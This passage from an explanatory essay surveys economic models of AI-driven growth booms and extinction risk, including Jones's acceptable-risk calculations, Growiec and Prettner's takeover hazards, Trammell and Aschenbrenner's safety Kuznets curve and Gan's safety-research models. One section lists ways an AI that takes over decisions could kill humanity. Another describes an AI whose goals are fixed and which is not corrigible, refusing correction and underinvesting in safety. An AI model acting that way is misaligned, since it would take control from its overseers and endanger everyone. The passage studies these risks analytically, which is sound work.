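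An earlier version of the same research, Barro's (2005) *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, distinguished disasters after which "the world goes on" from the end of the world, which could come from all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision. The world survives each period with probability exp(−q), which is the survival formula above with q in place of m. In the equations for asset returns, q adds to the rate at which people discount the future. So economists had an absorbing catastrophe in a standard model two decades ago. That model lacked a boom, because its world is equally likely to end in any year, however fast the economy is growing.

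Rietz's economy and Barro's basic one have no investment, so firms can't respond to danger. *Disasters Risk and Business Cycles* (Gourio 2009) added investment. In its model, a rise in the perceived probability of disaster makes investment collapse and causes a recession, even if the disaster never comes. But Gourio showed that if the probability is constant, the risk has no effect on the path of output and investment.

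That second result gives some support for leaving disasters out of growth models. If the hazard never changes, the boom might look the same with or without it until a disaster strikes. The support is limited because Gourio had in mind disasters like the Great Depression, and many people expect AI to change the hazard.

### A model with only the good switch

Rare jumps can also go upwards. Barro noted that adding windfalls as large and as likely as his disasters would barely change his results for asset prices, because people value a gain in consumption less than they fear an equal loss. In 2016 Jerry Tsai and Jessica Wachter published a model of an economy with several sectors that includes both rare booms and rare disasters.

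Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply the idea to AI. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. In any year the AI sector may have a boom, which multiplies its productivity by a fixed factor. In years without a boom, its productivity stays the same, so it never falls.

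Wachter and Wachter infer the size of a boom from the investment spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In 2022 the five firms invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment and that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, which implies a stock of about $620 billion. Actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. After subtracting the part that replaces old equipment, they calculate that the firms must want about 2.7 times as much equipment as they had. In the model, firms want 2.7 times as much equipment when productivity is 2.7 times as high, so that is the size of the boom.

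The calculation measures what managers believe, and managers may be wrong. They may also be overspending in a race that only some of them can win. To test the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from a factor of 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, so a race alone doesn't explain the spending. A mistaken belief shared by managers still could. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that if the boom fails to materialize, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history", which would be a bust rather than a catastrophe.

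The first boom has already happened by assumption. More may follow, with a 50 percent chance in 2029 and another 50 percent chance in 2030. That gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP from AI | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

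The last scenario is more modest than its name suggests. Wachter and Wachter calculate that reaching the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would take about three further booms. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom comes in a given year, and they cite the wide spread of AI forecasts in support. The probabilities don't come from data, so the 25, 50 and 25 percent are best read as a way of spreading the scenarios out.

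After 2030 the chance of a boom drops to about 4 percent a year. This figure is better supported, though not strongly. In May 2026 US shares cost about 94 times their annual dividends. If investors require a return of 8 percent after inflation, that price makes sense only if they expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent annual chance of multiplying productivity by 2.7 gives average growth close to that, at 6.8 percent a year.

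They then simulate 10,000 paths to 2050. From the moderate starting point, AI adds 30 percent to GDP on average, with a range of 5 to 58 percent between the 10th and 90th percentiles. From the singularity starting point, it adds 231 percent on average, with a range of 58 to 440 percent. In 44 percent of the simulations, no boom comes after 2030, and a few paths with five or more booms pull up the average.

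The lower ends of those ranges, 5 and 58 percent, are the gains that the economy had already made by 2030, and at worst nothing changes after that. The average is again far from a typical path, as it was for the economy that began in the boom regime. In that case the average obscured a growing chance of zero, whereas here any surprise is a gain.

### Adding the bad switch

Wachter and Wachter adapted their model from work on disasters, including Gourio's, but reversing the sign of the jump isn't enough to restore the disaster, because the models treat capital differently. In Gourio's model, a disaster reduces productivity and capital in the same proportion, so an extra machine in the smaller economy earns as much as before and firms have no reason to change how they invest. A boom in the Wachter model raises productivity but creates no equipment. The AI sector's output rises by 93 percent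 at once. Investment surges because firms now lack equipment, and output rises by another 39 percent as they build it.

A modeller adding a recoverable catastrophe would have to choose between these two treatments. A war that destroyed factories and killed workers in equal proportion would fit Gourio's assumption, but an engineered pandemic would not, because it would kill people and leave data centres intact. Productivity in the Wachter model includes the number of workers, so a pandemic would lower it without reducing the stock of equipment. The survivors would have more machines than they could use, and investment might nearly stop for years. The choice doesn't matter for extinction, because no one would be left to invest.

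The catastrophe would also have to reach the whole economy, because human extinction would affect the non-AI sector, which a boom in the model leaves untouched. Wachter and Wachter include an economy-wide disaster in the part of their paper on interest rates and share returns. It has a 3.6 percent chance each year and cuts consumption by about 14 percent. But it is an ordinary disaster of Barro's kind, equally likely before and after an AI boom, and they leave it out of their GDP paths.

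Adding an extinction hazard would also change the calibration if managers took the danger into account. A 2 percent hazard would act much like raising firms' required return by 2 points. If the hazard appeared along with the AI boom, firms would want less equipment at any given level of productivity, so justifying the same spending would take a boom of about 2.9-fold rather than 2.7-fold. Investment data can't distinguish the smaller boom without the hazard from the larger boom with it, because firms would spend $2,452 billion in both cases.

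The results would change far more than the calibration. If the model added a 2 percent annual hazard of catastrophe from 2030 to 2050 and kept everything else the same, the chance of survival to 2050 would be 67 percent, and the 10th percentile of GDP would be zero in every scenario. With the moderate starting point, average GDP in 2050 would be 13 percent below its level before the first boom. With the singularity starting point, it would be 121 percent above that level. Both figures exclude ordinary growth, as the model's paths do.

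The danger is the same in both scenarios, but it shows up in the average path only when the boom is small. If the faster scenario is more dangerous, a single hazard of 2 percent is too high for the moderate scenario or too low for the singularity.

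## Does the danger grow with the boom, and how much does that change the decision?

Whether people should want a boom depends on more than how dangerous it is. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. He expects the growth and the risk to come together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

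### What faster growth is worth

In his simplest model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and brings a probability m that everyone dies. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the probability of survival is e^(−mT). The years only measure how intensively people use the AI. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors consume c forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

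e^(−mT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming c. Death counts as zero.

One more year of AI costs m × u(c), the added chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. Society should therefore keep going as long as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / m

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, since economists value a year of that person's life at about $250,000 and the person consumes about $40,000 a year. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

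Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and the annual hazard is 1 percent. The right side is then 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, θ. If θ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise it from 6 to 10 years of consumption. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If θ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

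If the hazard is 2 percent, the right side falls to 5, which is below the value of life today, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration, and nobody can yet rule out either. The boom in the three-regime model, with 15 percent growth and a 2 percent hazard, would pass his test for about seven years with log utility and about one year if θ is 2.

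The answer changes so much between θ = 1 and θ = 2 because utility has an upper limit whenever θ is above 1. With θ at 2 and the value of life at 6, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that infinite wealth could bring. With log utility (θ = 1), well-being has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in wealth can justify almost any gamble.

In Jones's other model, AI is a one-off risk. When society adopts the technology, there is some probability that everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, growth rises permanently above its usual 2 percent. The table gives the highest probability of extinction at which adoption would still be worthwhile.

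| θ | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and lives last twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1 percent for infinite consumption is easy to check. If people would otherwise stay at today's level, which is six-sevenths of the maximum utility, reaching the maximum would justify a one-in-seven chance of death. But at Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the justified risk falls to one in fourteen, or about 7.1 percent.

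Longer lives change the result much more than infinite wealth does. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of these extra years. The lower death rate can also be compared directly with the risk of extinction, since both change the chance of being alive.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with θ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives.

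The 91 percent figure is probably a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and there is good reason to agree, because only extinction leaves nobody to rebuild. Giving extinction extra weight would lower every number in the table, especially those that depend on longer lives.

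Jones also leaves out spending on safety, and notes that it might be best to delay AI until such spending has reduced the risk as far as it can. He studies this spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

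### Catastrophes that come later

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a danger that continues after AI arrives. They compare a world in which people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI systems take over the main decisions and growth speeds up.

Growiec and Prettner tie the boom to the danger from the start, because they think an economy can't grow explosively while it waits for slow human decisions. In Sytsma's Agent World, however, growth speeds up while people keep AI under control. If that is possible, people could have some of the boom without the gamble that Growiec and Prettner analyse.

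They describe five ways a takeover could go wrong:

- The AI has no interest in people and uses the resources they need for something else.
- It pursues too narrow a version of human welfare and stops providing something essential, such as fresh water or breathable air.
- It pursues too wide a version and produces something lethal, such as a new drug or virus.
- Growth has side effects, such as pollution or the spread of dangerous weapons, that build up until they kill everyone.
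- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it, which they might or might not survive.

Only the first danger has to occur immediately. Harm from a narrow or wide goal may require a technology that doesn't exist yet. These later dangers can also arise with an AI that starts out well aligned but isn't corrigible, meaning it won't revise its goals when new information shows they were mistaken.

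To put dates on the danger, Growiec and Prettner use three kinds of hazard. In the simplest, extinction is certain at a fixed date. In another, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

m(t) = ε × log C(t)

Here C(t) is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and ε measures how strongly wealth feeds the danger. When consumption grows at a steady rate g, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the hazard does too. In the last kind, the hazard rises towards a ceiling m̄:

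m(t) = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1)))

where ζ sets how quickly it gets there. In both cases extinction is certain in the end, because the hazard never falls.

The logarithmic hazard gives a neat formula for how long humanity can expect to last. Suppose that consumption starts at the subsistence level, so that log C(t) is gt and the hazard is εgt. The hazard accumulated by year t is then εgt²/2, and the survival probability is exp(−εgt²/2). Adding up that probability over all future years gives the expected lifespan:

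√(π / (2εg))

If ε is 0.001, humanity can expect to last about 177 years after the takeover at 5 percent growth, but only 72 years at 30 percent. Growth six times as fast divides the expected lifespan by about 2.4, the square root of six. People in the faster economy would have fewer years but consume far more in them, so which future is better again depends on θ.

The table shows the most danger that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept, assuming a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic.

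| Form of the danger | θ = 1.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a fixed date | No sooner than 196 years | No sooner than 42 years |
| Chance of extinction at once | 0.28% | 45% |
| Chance of extinction after 50 years | 1.24% | 100% |
| Hazard rising with log consumption | Almost none | ε of 0.0009 |
| Hazard rising to a ceiling | Ceiling of 0.009% a year | Ceiling of 1.7% a year |

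(One passage in the paper has 0.0028 percent for the chance of extinction at once. That is a slip, since the paper's table and its later summary both have 0.28 percent.)

With log utility, the planner would accept everyone's certain death in 42 years, because by then consumption would have risen more than 300,000-fold. The planner would therefore also accept any probability of extinction after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner include log utility partly because the decision may be made by a few political leaders and company bosses, who they suspect are unusually willing to gamble.

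### What a delay is worth

When θ is 1.5, moving extinction from the day of the takeover to 50 years later more than quadruples the acceptable probability, from 0.28 to 1.24 percent. (The second figure allows for an extra 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction, which makes little difference.) A one-off risk is therefore much less acceptable than a delayed catastrophe with the same total probability, and a model that doesn't date the catastrophe can't distinguish them.

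Almost all of the difference comes from discounting. At 3 percent a year, everything that happens after year 50 counts for e^(−0.03 × 50), or 22 percent, of what it would count for today. A catastrophe in year 50 is therefore about four and a half times easier to accept. Growiec and Prettner's results at other discount rates follow the same rule:

| Discount rate | Acceptable chance of extinction at once | Acceptable chance after 50 years | Ratio |
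|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.080% | 0.085% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 1.6 |
| 3% | 0.28% | 1.24% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 0.28% | 3.34% | 12.0 |

The date of extinction hardly matters to someone who gives future generations nearly the same weight as living people. That person needs only the probability that extinction will ever happen. But the date matters a great deal at the discount rates economists usually apply to public investments. So the value of modelling the timing of a catastrophe depends on an ethical choice as well as on facts about AI.

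The levels in these tables are less reliable than the ratios. They imply that people start with about 47,000 times the subsistence level of consumption. An average American consumes close to $47,000 a year, so the figure may amount to setting subsistence at $1 a year. When θ is 1.5, this starting level makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With life so valuable and extra consumption nearly worthless, it isn't surprising that the planner rejects almost every gamble.

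If consumption instead starts at 16 times subsistence, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's model. The acceptable chance of immediate extinction then rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction falls from 196 years to about 63. The acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years rises to about 68 percent, which is still a little over four times the acceptable chance of immediate extinction. Timing therefore still matters under this assumption, even though the paper's headline numbers no longer hold.

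The starting level of consumption also affects the hazards. The logarithm of 47,000 is about 10.8, so an ε of 0.001 means a hazard of 1.1 percent a year before any growth has happened. Expected lifespans then fall from 177 and 72 years to about 72 and 47. The hazard with a ceiling starts at 90 percent of its maximum, so it is nearly constant. In both cases, much of the danger comes from the takeover rather than the growth that follows. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with θ of 1.5 should never accept a hazard that rises with log consumption. But if consumption starts at 16 times subsistence, the planner would accept an ε of up to about 0.0005, which means a hazard that starts at 0.14 percent a year and reaches 0.9 percent after 50 years.

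Their conclusion about spending holds up better. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the share is still about 80 percent. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, giving up 87.5 percent would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. These shares are upper limits, because they assume the spending would remove the risk entirely, and nobody knows how to do that.

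### When growth makes people safer

In Growiec and Prettner's bleakest cases, the AI does nothing to reduce the danger as it builds up, but richer people might do a good deal to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely, even when each new technology is more dangerous than the last. They give two reasons, only one of which depends on wealth.

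The other reason is that faster progress shortens the time spent in danger. Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The total danger is then the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent at that level, added up over all levels. Moving faster shortens each of those times and so lowers the total. Standing still at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain eventually. If the hazard never falls towards zero, extinction is certain at any speed, so faster progress can't make it more likely, although it may bring it forward.

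This argument applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which comes from living with dangerous technology, but not to transition risk, which comes from developing it. If each new AI system is an experiment with some chance of killing everyone, running the experiments faster doesn't reduce their number. Running several at once might be worse, because people have less time to learn from each.

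For each of these possibilities, the table gives the chance of surviving a tenfold advance in technology. All of them assume the same 1 percent annual hazard when technology grows by 5 percent a year.

| How the hazard responds to speed | 5% growth | 15% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% a year | 63% | 86% | 93% |
| It rises in proportion to speed | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| It rises with the square of speed | 63% | 25% | 6% |

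Someone who had only seen 5 percent growth couldn't tell the three rows apart. At 30 percent, growing fast is the best protection available in one row and extremely dangerous in another. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real disagreement that data from ordinary growth can't settle.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about wealth starts from the same fact as Jones's. As people grow richer, extra consumption becomes worth less to them and survival becomes worth more, so they give up more of one for the other. In the phrase of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they "pivot to safety". The model has a planner who consumes a share x of what the economy could produce and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

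m = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The exponent α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β how much sacrifice reduces it.

At first the planner gives up no consumption, because consumption is precious and the future is not yet very valuable, so the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

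Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with growth of 2 percent a year, θ of 1.5 and a hazard today of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology leapt ahead by ten years, the hazard would jump to 0.12 percent, but people would skip the danger of the intervening decade, and their chance of long-run survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small, and several of the inputs were chosen mainly to make a clear chart, but the argument depends on the direction of the change rather than its size.

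The result depends on three conditions, one of which is that θ is above 1. If θ is 1 or less, people want more consumption so strongly that they never buy enough safety, and extinction is eventually certain. A high θ therefore leads to caution in Jones's model and to long-run survival in this one, because here the planner can respond by spending on safety.

The model also requires β to be larger than α, which means the hazard would fall if society kept consumption constant and put all its new output into safety. Some dangers may not meet this condition. In the abstract of the original 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive. Even when the condition holds, safety greatly slows the growth of consumption. With the values in the illustration, consumption eventually grows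 by 0.8 percent a year instead of a possible 2 percent, and the share given up for safety approaches 100 percent.

Finally, the planner has to choose well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for a planner who cares little about the distant future, but not for one who ignores the danger or can't control it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that such fears don't fade as they get richer. The objection seems strong for AI, where companies compete intensely with each other, and so do countries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

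The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to the 2020 version. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that the model makes consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The later version partly addresses this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, though it still relies on consumption to make people want safety.

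Safety spending also makes transition risk less of a problem for the argument. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, faster progress can reduce the total danger even if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. With θ at 1.5 and β at 2, the hazard could rise with almost the fifth power of speed before a brief acceleration did harm. This surprisingly generous limit comes from assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments at no extra cost. Testing wastewater for new viruses works that way, since the same test covers every laboratory in a city, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model overstates this advantage.

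Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state the conclusion more carefully in the abstract of a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. The growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high, and consumption and survival can conflict only when growth exceeds that rate. An AI boom is the case most likely to exceed it, since at 30 percent growth the ten-year leap in their example would take about eight months.

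### Safety that takes time

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, safety spending works immediately. But if learning to control AI takes years of research, a fast boom may be over before the research is done. In the economist Li Gan's models, a company divides its computing power between customers, research on AI capabilities and research on AI safety. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the later risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

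*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Some of the danger builds up for as long as a system is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability. Slowing down therefore adds to the danger from use but gives safety research more time.

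In this model the extra time is usually worth having. One policy puts all computing power into safety research and then follows the original development path several months late. The loss is smaller than it sounds because the company's computing power quadruples in a year. After a year's delay, the company can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to keep improving safety. In Gan's version of the policy, which keeps both the monthly risk and the delay within fixed limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received.

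A related model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), assumes that a year of safety research cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. If that year came before the 18 months began, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 39 percent, not counting any danger during the extra year.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers increasing safety research without slowing AI development, by taking the computing power from customers. In Gan's model, that alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The research does the most good early on, because knowledge gained then protects against more of the danger still to come. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people wait until they are rich before they spend on safety, but the danger in Gan's model comes too soon for that.

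None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which Gan calls the central unknown. If the research is unproductive, slowing down mostly prolongs the danger. Still, his models and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Speed helps when safety comes from wealth or later technology, and when most of the danger comes from staying at the current level of technology, while delay helps when safety comes from research that takes time. An AI boom could involve all of these at once, so if a model includes only one, that choice largely determines its conclusion.

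### If AI systems choose

The arguments for growing rich before spending on safety all assume that people will still control the money by then. Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if an AI controls it instead. If the AI is corrigible, they expect it to notice the rising danger and respond much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would. If its goals became fixed before anyone understood the danger, it may never spend anything on safety. If it never does, the hazard keeps rising with consumption, and extinction is eventually certain.

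The argument about wealth fails in that case, since being richer helps only if whoever decides wants to buy safety. The argument about time spent in danger can still hold if more advanced technology happens to be safer in itself, because moving quickly through the dangerous stage then helps no matter who is in charge. But that would be luck, and if the technology isn't safer, faster growth only brings the catastrophe sooner.

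This could happen even under an AI that cares about people. Suppose it values human consumption and survival, but gives extra consumption the value it has with log utility. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, it would put some resources into safety but never enough, and humanity would eventually die out. Growiec and Prettner think that even a well-meaning AI would almost certainly weigh some things differently from the people it governs. A difference in θ that would matter little in most economic models could determine whether anyone survives.

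If people expect to hand over control, they have to do the most important safety work before the handover. Waiting still has some value, because a richer society can afford more research. But another year of waiting helps only if people are still in control at the end of it, and in a fast boom they may not know how many years of control they have left.

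## Is a regime switch better than separate scenarios or a simple adjustment?

A regime switch adds several unknowns to a growth model, including how the hazard responds to growth and safety spending, and what happens to any survivors. Modellers have three simpler ways to allow for catastrophe. They can present a boom and a catastrophe as separate scenarios, as Wynne and Derr did. They can estimate a single probability of disaster and scale down the value of the boom to match, as in Jones's model of a one-off risk. Or they can model only the boom and raise the discount rate. Each method gives the same answer as a switch for some questions, and raising the discount rate does so surprisingly often.

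### A constant hazard works like impatience

Suppose a planner adds up people's well-being over all future dates, discounts it at the rate ρ, and counts extinction as zero. If survival were certain, welfare would be

∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt

Now add a constant hazard m that nobody can alter. The chance that people are still alive at date t is e^(−mt), so expected welfare is

∫ e^(−ρt) × e^(−mt) × u(c_t) dt = ∫ e^(−(ρ+m)t) u(c_t) dt

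The right-hand side also equals the welfare of a perfectly safe society that discounts the future at ρ + m. If ρ is 1 percent and m is 2 percent, the endangered society should save and invest exactly as a safe one would at a discount rate of 3 percent. The modeller therefore doesn't need random dates or a third regime, and can report the survival probability separately.

The hazard doesn't have to be constant, as long as people's choices don't affect it. If the hazard is 2 percent a year for twenty years and then falls to zero, the planner can discount at 3 percent for those twenty years and at 1 percent afterwards.

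A one-off probability can also replace the hazard, but only after the planner has chosen a discount rate. If well-being is steady, a constant hazard m lowers welfare by the fraction m/(ρ + m), where ρ is the discount rate. A 2 percent hazard is as bad as an immediate 40 percent chance of extinction at a 3 percent discount rate, and as bad as a 67 percent chance at a 1 percent rate. This fraction expresses the timing effect that Growiec and Prettner found as a single number.

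### Where the shortcut fails

Suppose well-being is steady at 1 unit a year, ρ is 1 percent and the hazard is 2 percent. Welfare is then 1/0.03, or 33.3. If a safety programme would reduce well-being by 1 percent each year and halve the hazard, it would raise welfare to 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. But an analyst who had fixed the discount rate at 3 percent would calculate 0.99/0.03, or 33.0, and reject the programme.

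The analyst could fix this by using a lower discount rate for the programme. That works if each policy has its own known hazard. If the hazard depends on how advanced technology is or how fast it grows, each path the planner considers has a different discount rate, which changes from year to year. To work out those rates, the analyst has to model the hazard explicitly.

The shortcut can also make a danger that calls for caution look like a reason to hurry. Postponing a benefit for a year reduces its value by about 1 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, and by about 3 percent at a rate of 3 percent. The extra hurry makes sense if the danger comes from asteroids, because people should enjoy the boom while they can, but it makes much less sense if the boom itself creates the danger.

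Survivors cause a different problem. Let W(k) be the value of the future to people who live through the switch and inherit capital k. Expected welfare becomes

∫ e^(−(ρ+m)t) × [u(c_t) + m × W(k_t)] dt

The discount rate is still ρ + m, but a new term accounts for the chance that the switch comes at date t and the survivors carry on with whatever is left. Dropping that term doesn't change the planner's choices if W is zero, or if nothing people do before the switch affects it. Otherwise, dropping it can lead the model to predict the opposite of what people would do.

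A hypothetical household earns $100 this year and expects to earn $100 next year. It has log utility, doesn't discount the future, and can save or borrow without interest. With no risk of disaster, it would spend all its income each year. The table shows its best choice this year if there is a 20 percent chance of disaster before next year.

| What the disaster does | Best choice this year |
|---|---|
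| Kills everyone | Borrow $11 |
| Halves income but leaves savings intact | Save $8 |
| Halves both income and savings | Neither save nor borrow |

A higher discount rate always makes people spend more now, so using it to represent a recoverable disaster would predict a spending spree when people ought to be building up reserves. In *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg model a sudden loss of productivity that global warming brings forward. Their planner accumulates extra capital as a precaution and also taxes carbon, in proportion to how much each extra unit of carbon raises the risk of the loss. The tax makes the loss less likely, so the planner needs less extra capital.

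Separate scenarios don't solve this problem either. The household would save $25 if it knew that its income would halve, and nothing if it knew that its income was safe. Weighting those two plans by their probabilities gives $5, which is too little. The household can't follow either plan, because it has to choose before it knows which future it is in. A scenario can describe preparations for an uncertain disaster, but the modeller has to derive them from a model that includes the uncertainty.

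### How climate economists added tipping points

Climate economists have already had a version of this argument. They use integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate with a simple economy, to work out how far to cut emissions. According to *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015), most of these models made damage depend only on the current temperature, so it was smooth, predictable and reversible. Later models added tipping points, at which warming sets off a change that cooling the planet would not reverse, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet.

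*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who knows that a climate tipping point exists but not where it is. Each period, the policymaker observes how the climate responds and updates the estimate of the threshold. If the planet passes 2°C of warming without tipping, for example, the threshold must be higher. The possibility of tipping makes the best carbon tax rise more steeply over time and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The danger comes from reaching temperatures that haven't been reached before, so it resembles the transition risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe for new technologies.

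Cai and Lontzek (2019), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, published a model in which both the economy and the climate are uncertain. A working-paper version, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017), *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, sets out the tipping process in detail. The chance of tipping in any year is

1 − exp(−λ × (T − T₀))

where T is the temperature, T₀ is the level below which tipping can't happen, and λ is 0.0035. Each extra degree therefore adds about 0.35 percentage points to the annual chance. A warm planet remains in danger every year even if it gets no warmer, which makes this a state risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms.

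Once tipping begins, nobody can stop it. The damage arrives in stages over about 50 years and ends at one of three levels, averaging 5 percent of output. The planner learns which level only when tipping starts. The last stage is an absorbing state, but it leaves the economy only a little poorer.

This modest danger has a large effect on the social cost of carbon, which is the economic loss from emitting one more ton. Without tipping, the model's estimate for 2005 is $94 per ton of carbon, or about $26 per ton of carbon dioxide. Including the risk of tipping doubles it to $188 per ton of carbon, even though there is a 75 percent chance that tipping won't begin before 2150. If nobody cuts emissions, tipping adds almost nothing to total damage before 2050 and at most 40 percent, in the late 2100s.

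This is partly because the planner discounts the damage less. The discount rate implied by the carbon cost falls from 3.7 percent without tipping to 2.4 percent with it, while the return on ordinary investment hardly changes. Ordinary warming destroys a share of output, so preventing it saves most when people are already rich. The loss from tipping is permanent and has little to do with short-run ups and downs in consumption, so Cai and colleagues compare preventing it to buying insurance. The usual adjustment for danger raises the discount rate, which is right for an extinction hazard that no one can alter, but the regime switch here lowers the appropriate rate.

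The size of the effect depends heavily on assumptions about how people value risk and the future, as well as on tipping. Cai and colleagues extended DICE, a model built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. With preferences close to those in DICE, the carbon cost without tipping is only $37. Changing the preferences raises it to $94, still without tipping. The 2015 draft reported a fivefold increase, from $38 to $189, apparently because its baseline used the older preferences. So the switch accounts for a doubling, and the change in preferences accounts for the rest.

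The 2015 draft also suggests that studying dangers one at a time and adding up the results can mislead. The carbon cost is $61 with uncertain economic growth alone and $189 with tipping alone. With both in the model it is $125, less than with tipping alone.

Some switches add little. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) reports that Nordhaus later found the risk of losing the Greenland ice sheet adds only slightly to the total cost of climate change. But one tipping point can make others more likely, and Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, model three that interact in this way. As a compromise, Dietz and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, summarize the effects of tipping points in a single damage function that modellers can put into simpler models. Economists could derive a similar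 correction for AI catastrophe, but they would first have to build a detailed model of it.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the worst cases

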